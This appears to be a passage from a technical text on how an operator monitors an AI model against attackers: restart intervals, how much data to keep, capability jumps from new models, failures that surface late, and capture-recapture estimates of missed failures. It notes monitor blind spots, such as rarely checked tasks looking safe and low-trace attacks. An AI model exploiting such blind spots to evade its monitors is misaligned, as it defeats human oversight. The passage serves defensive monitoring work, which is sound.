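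Restarting the learning at intervals is a simple response, because the learner is then compared with a new fixed plan after each restart. But short intervals weaken the guarantee. With losses of up to 12, five types of attacker and a restart every 1,000 attacks, the explicit bound above allows an average regret of 1.7, which is more than the 1.30 that adapting to the change would save here.

The same trade-off determines how much old data to keep. Suppose a model currently fails on 20% of hostile coding requests, the rate has been rising steadily, and the operator checks 100 such requests a week. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of an estimate of the current failure rate that averages results from the most recent weeks.

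| Weeks of data kept | Rate rises 0.1 points a week | Rate rises 1 point a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 7.5 |

Sixteen weeks of data give the best estimate in the table when the rate changes slowly and by far the worst when it changes quickly. An operator that doesn't know how fast the rate changes can compute averages over both a short and a long period, and drop the older data when the two differ by more than chance would explain.

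Averaging past attack outcomes over any period gives a poor estimate of the danger when attackers' abilities jump. If a new model lets attackers break into systems they never breached with earlier models, a defender relying on the earlier record would have estimated the danger as close to zero. After fifty failed attacks and then ten successful ones, the average success rate is 17%, but the current rate is close to 100%.

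The operator knows when new models are released, so it can test them then instead of waiting for attacks to reveal what they can do. It should then discard only the data that the release makes obsolete. If the operator replaces its own weak model, the old model's failure rates are useless, but the operator's estimates of how much harm a wrong dose or a stolen password does are still valid. If attackers get a better model, the operator's records of which attacks are too difficult to worry about become obsolete first.

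### Failures that surface late or never

An operator that learns from incidents tends to give more protection to tasks whose failures show up quickly. Broken code may crash within minutes, while harm from a wrong dose can take weeks to reach the operator. Suppose the operator hears of every code failure but only 40% of medicines failures before it next updates its plan. The average loss from a medicines failure then appears to be 4 instead of 10. The operator cuts coverage of medicines tasks from 62.5% to 40%, and attackers who know the true loss cause an average loss of 6 per attack instead of 3.75.

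If the operator knows from older cases what share of failures normally surfaces in that time, it can divide the observed loss by that share, and 4/0.4 gives the correct loss of 10. It should make this correction separately for each task. It also has to check that the share hasn't changed, since a new attack that leaves fewer traces would make the task look safer than it is.

Undetected failures are harder to correct for, especially if the operator looks for failures mainly in covered requests. Tasks with little coverage then appear safe because the operator rarely checks them, and the next plan covers them even less. Random checks on uncovered requests break this cycle, so the operator should reserve a fixed part of its budget for them.

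An operator can roughly estimate how many failures it has missed by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose users report 40 dangerous answers in a month, an automatic checker finds 60, and 24 appear on both lists. The checker found 24 of the 40 that users reported, or 60%. If it finds the same share of all failures, there were about 100. The two lists together contain 76, so both missed about 24. If users and the checker tend to miss the same failures, the true number is higher. The operator can test for this by planting known failures, including disguised ones, in a closed test environment and counting how many its checks find.
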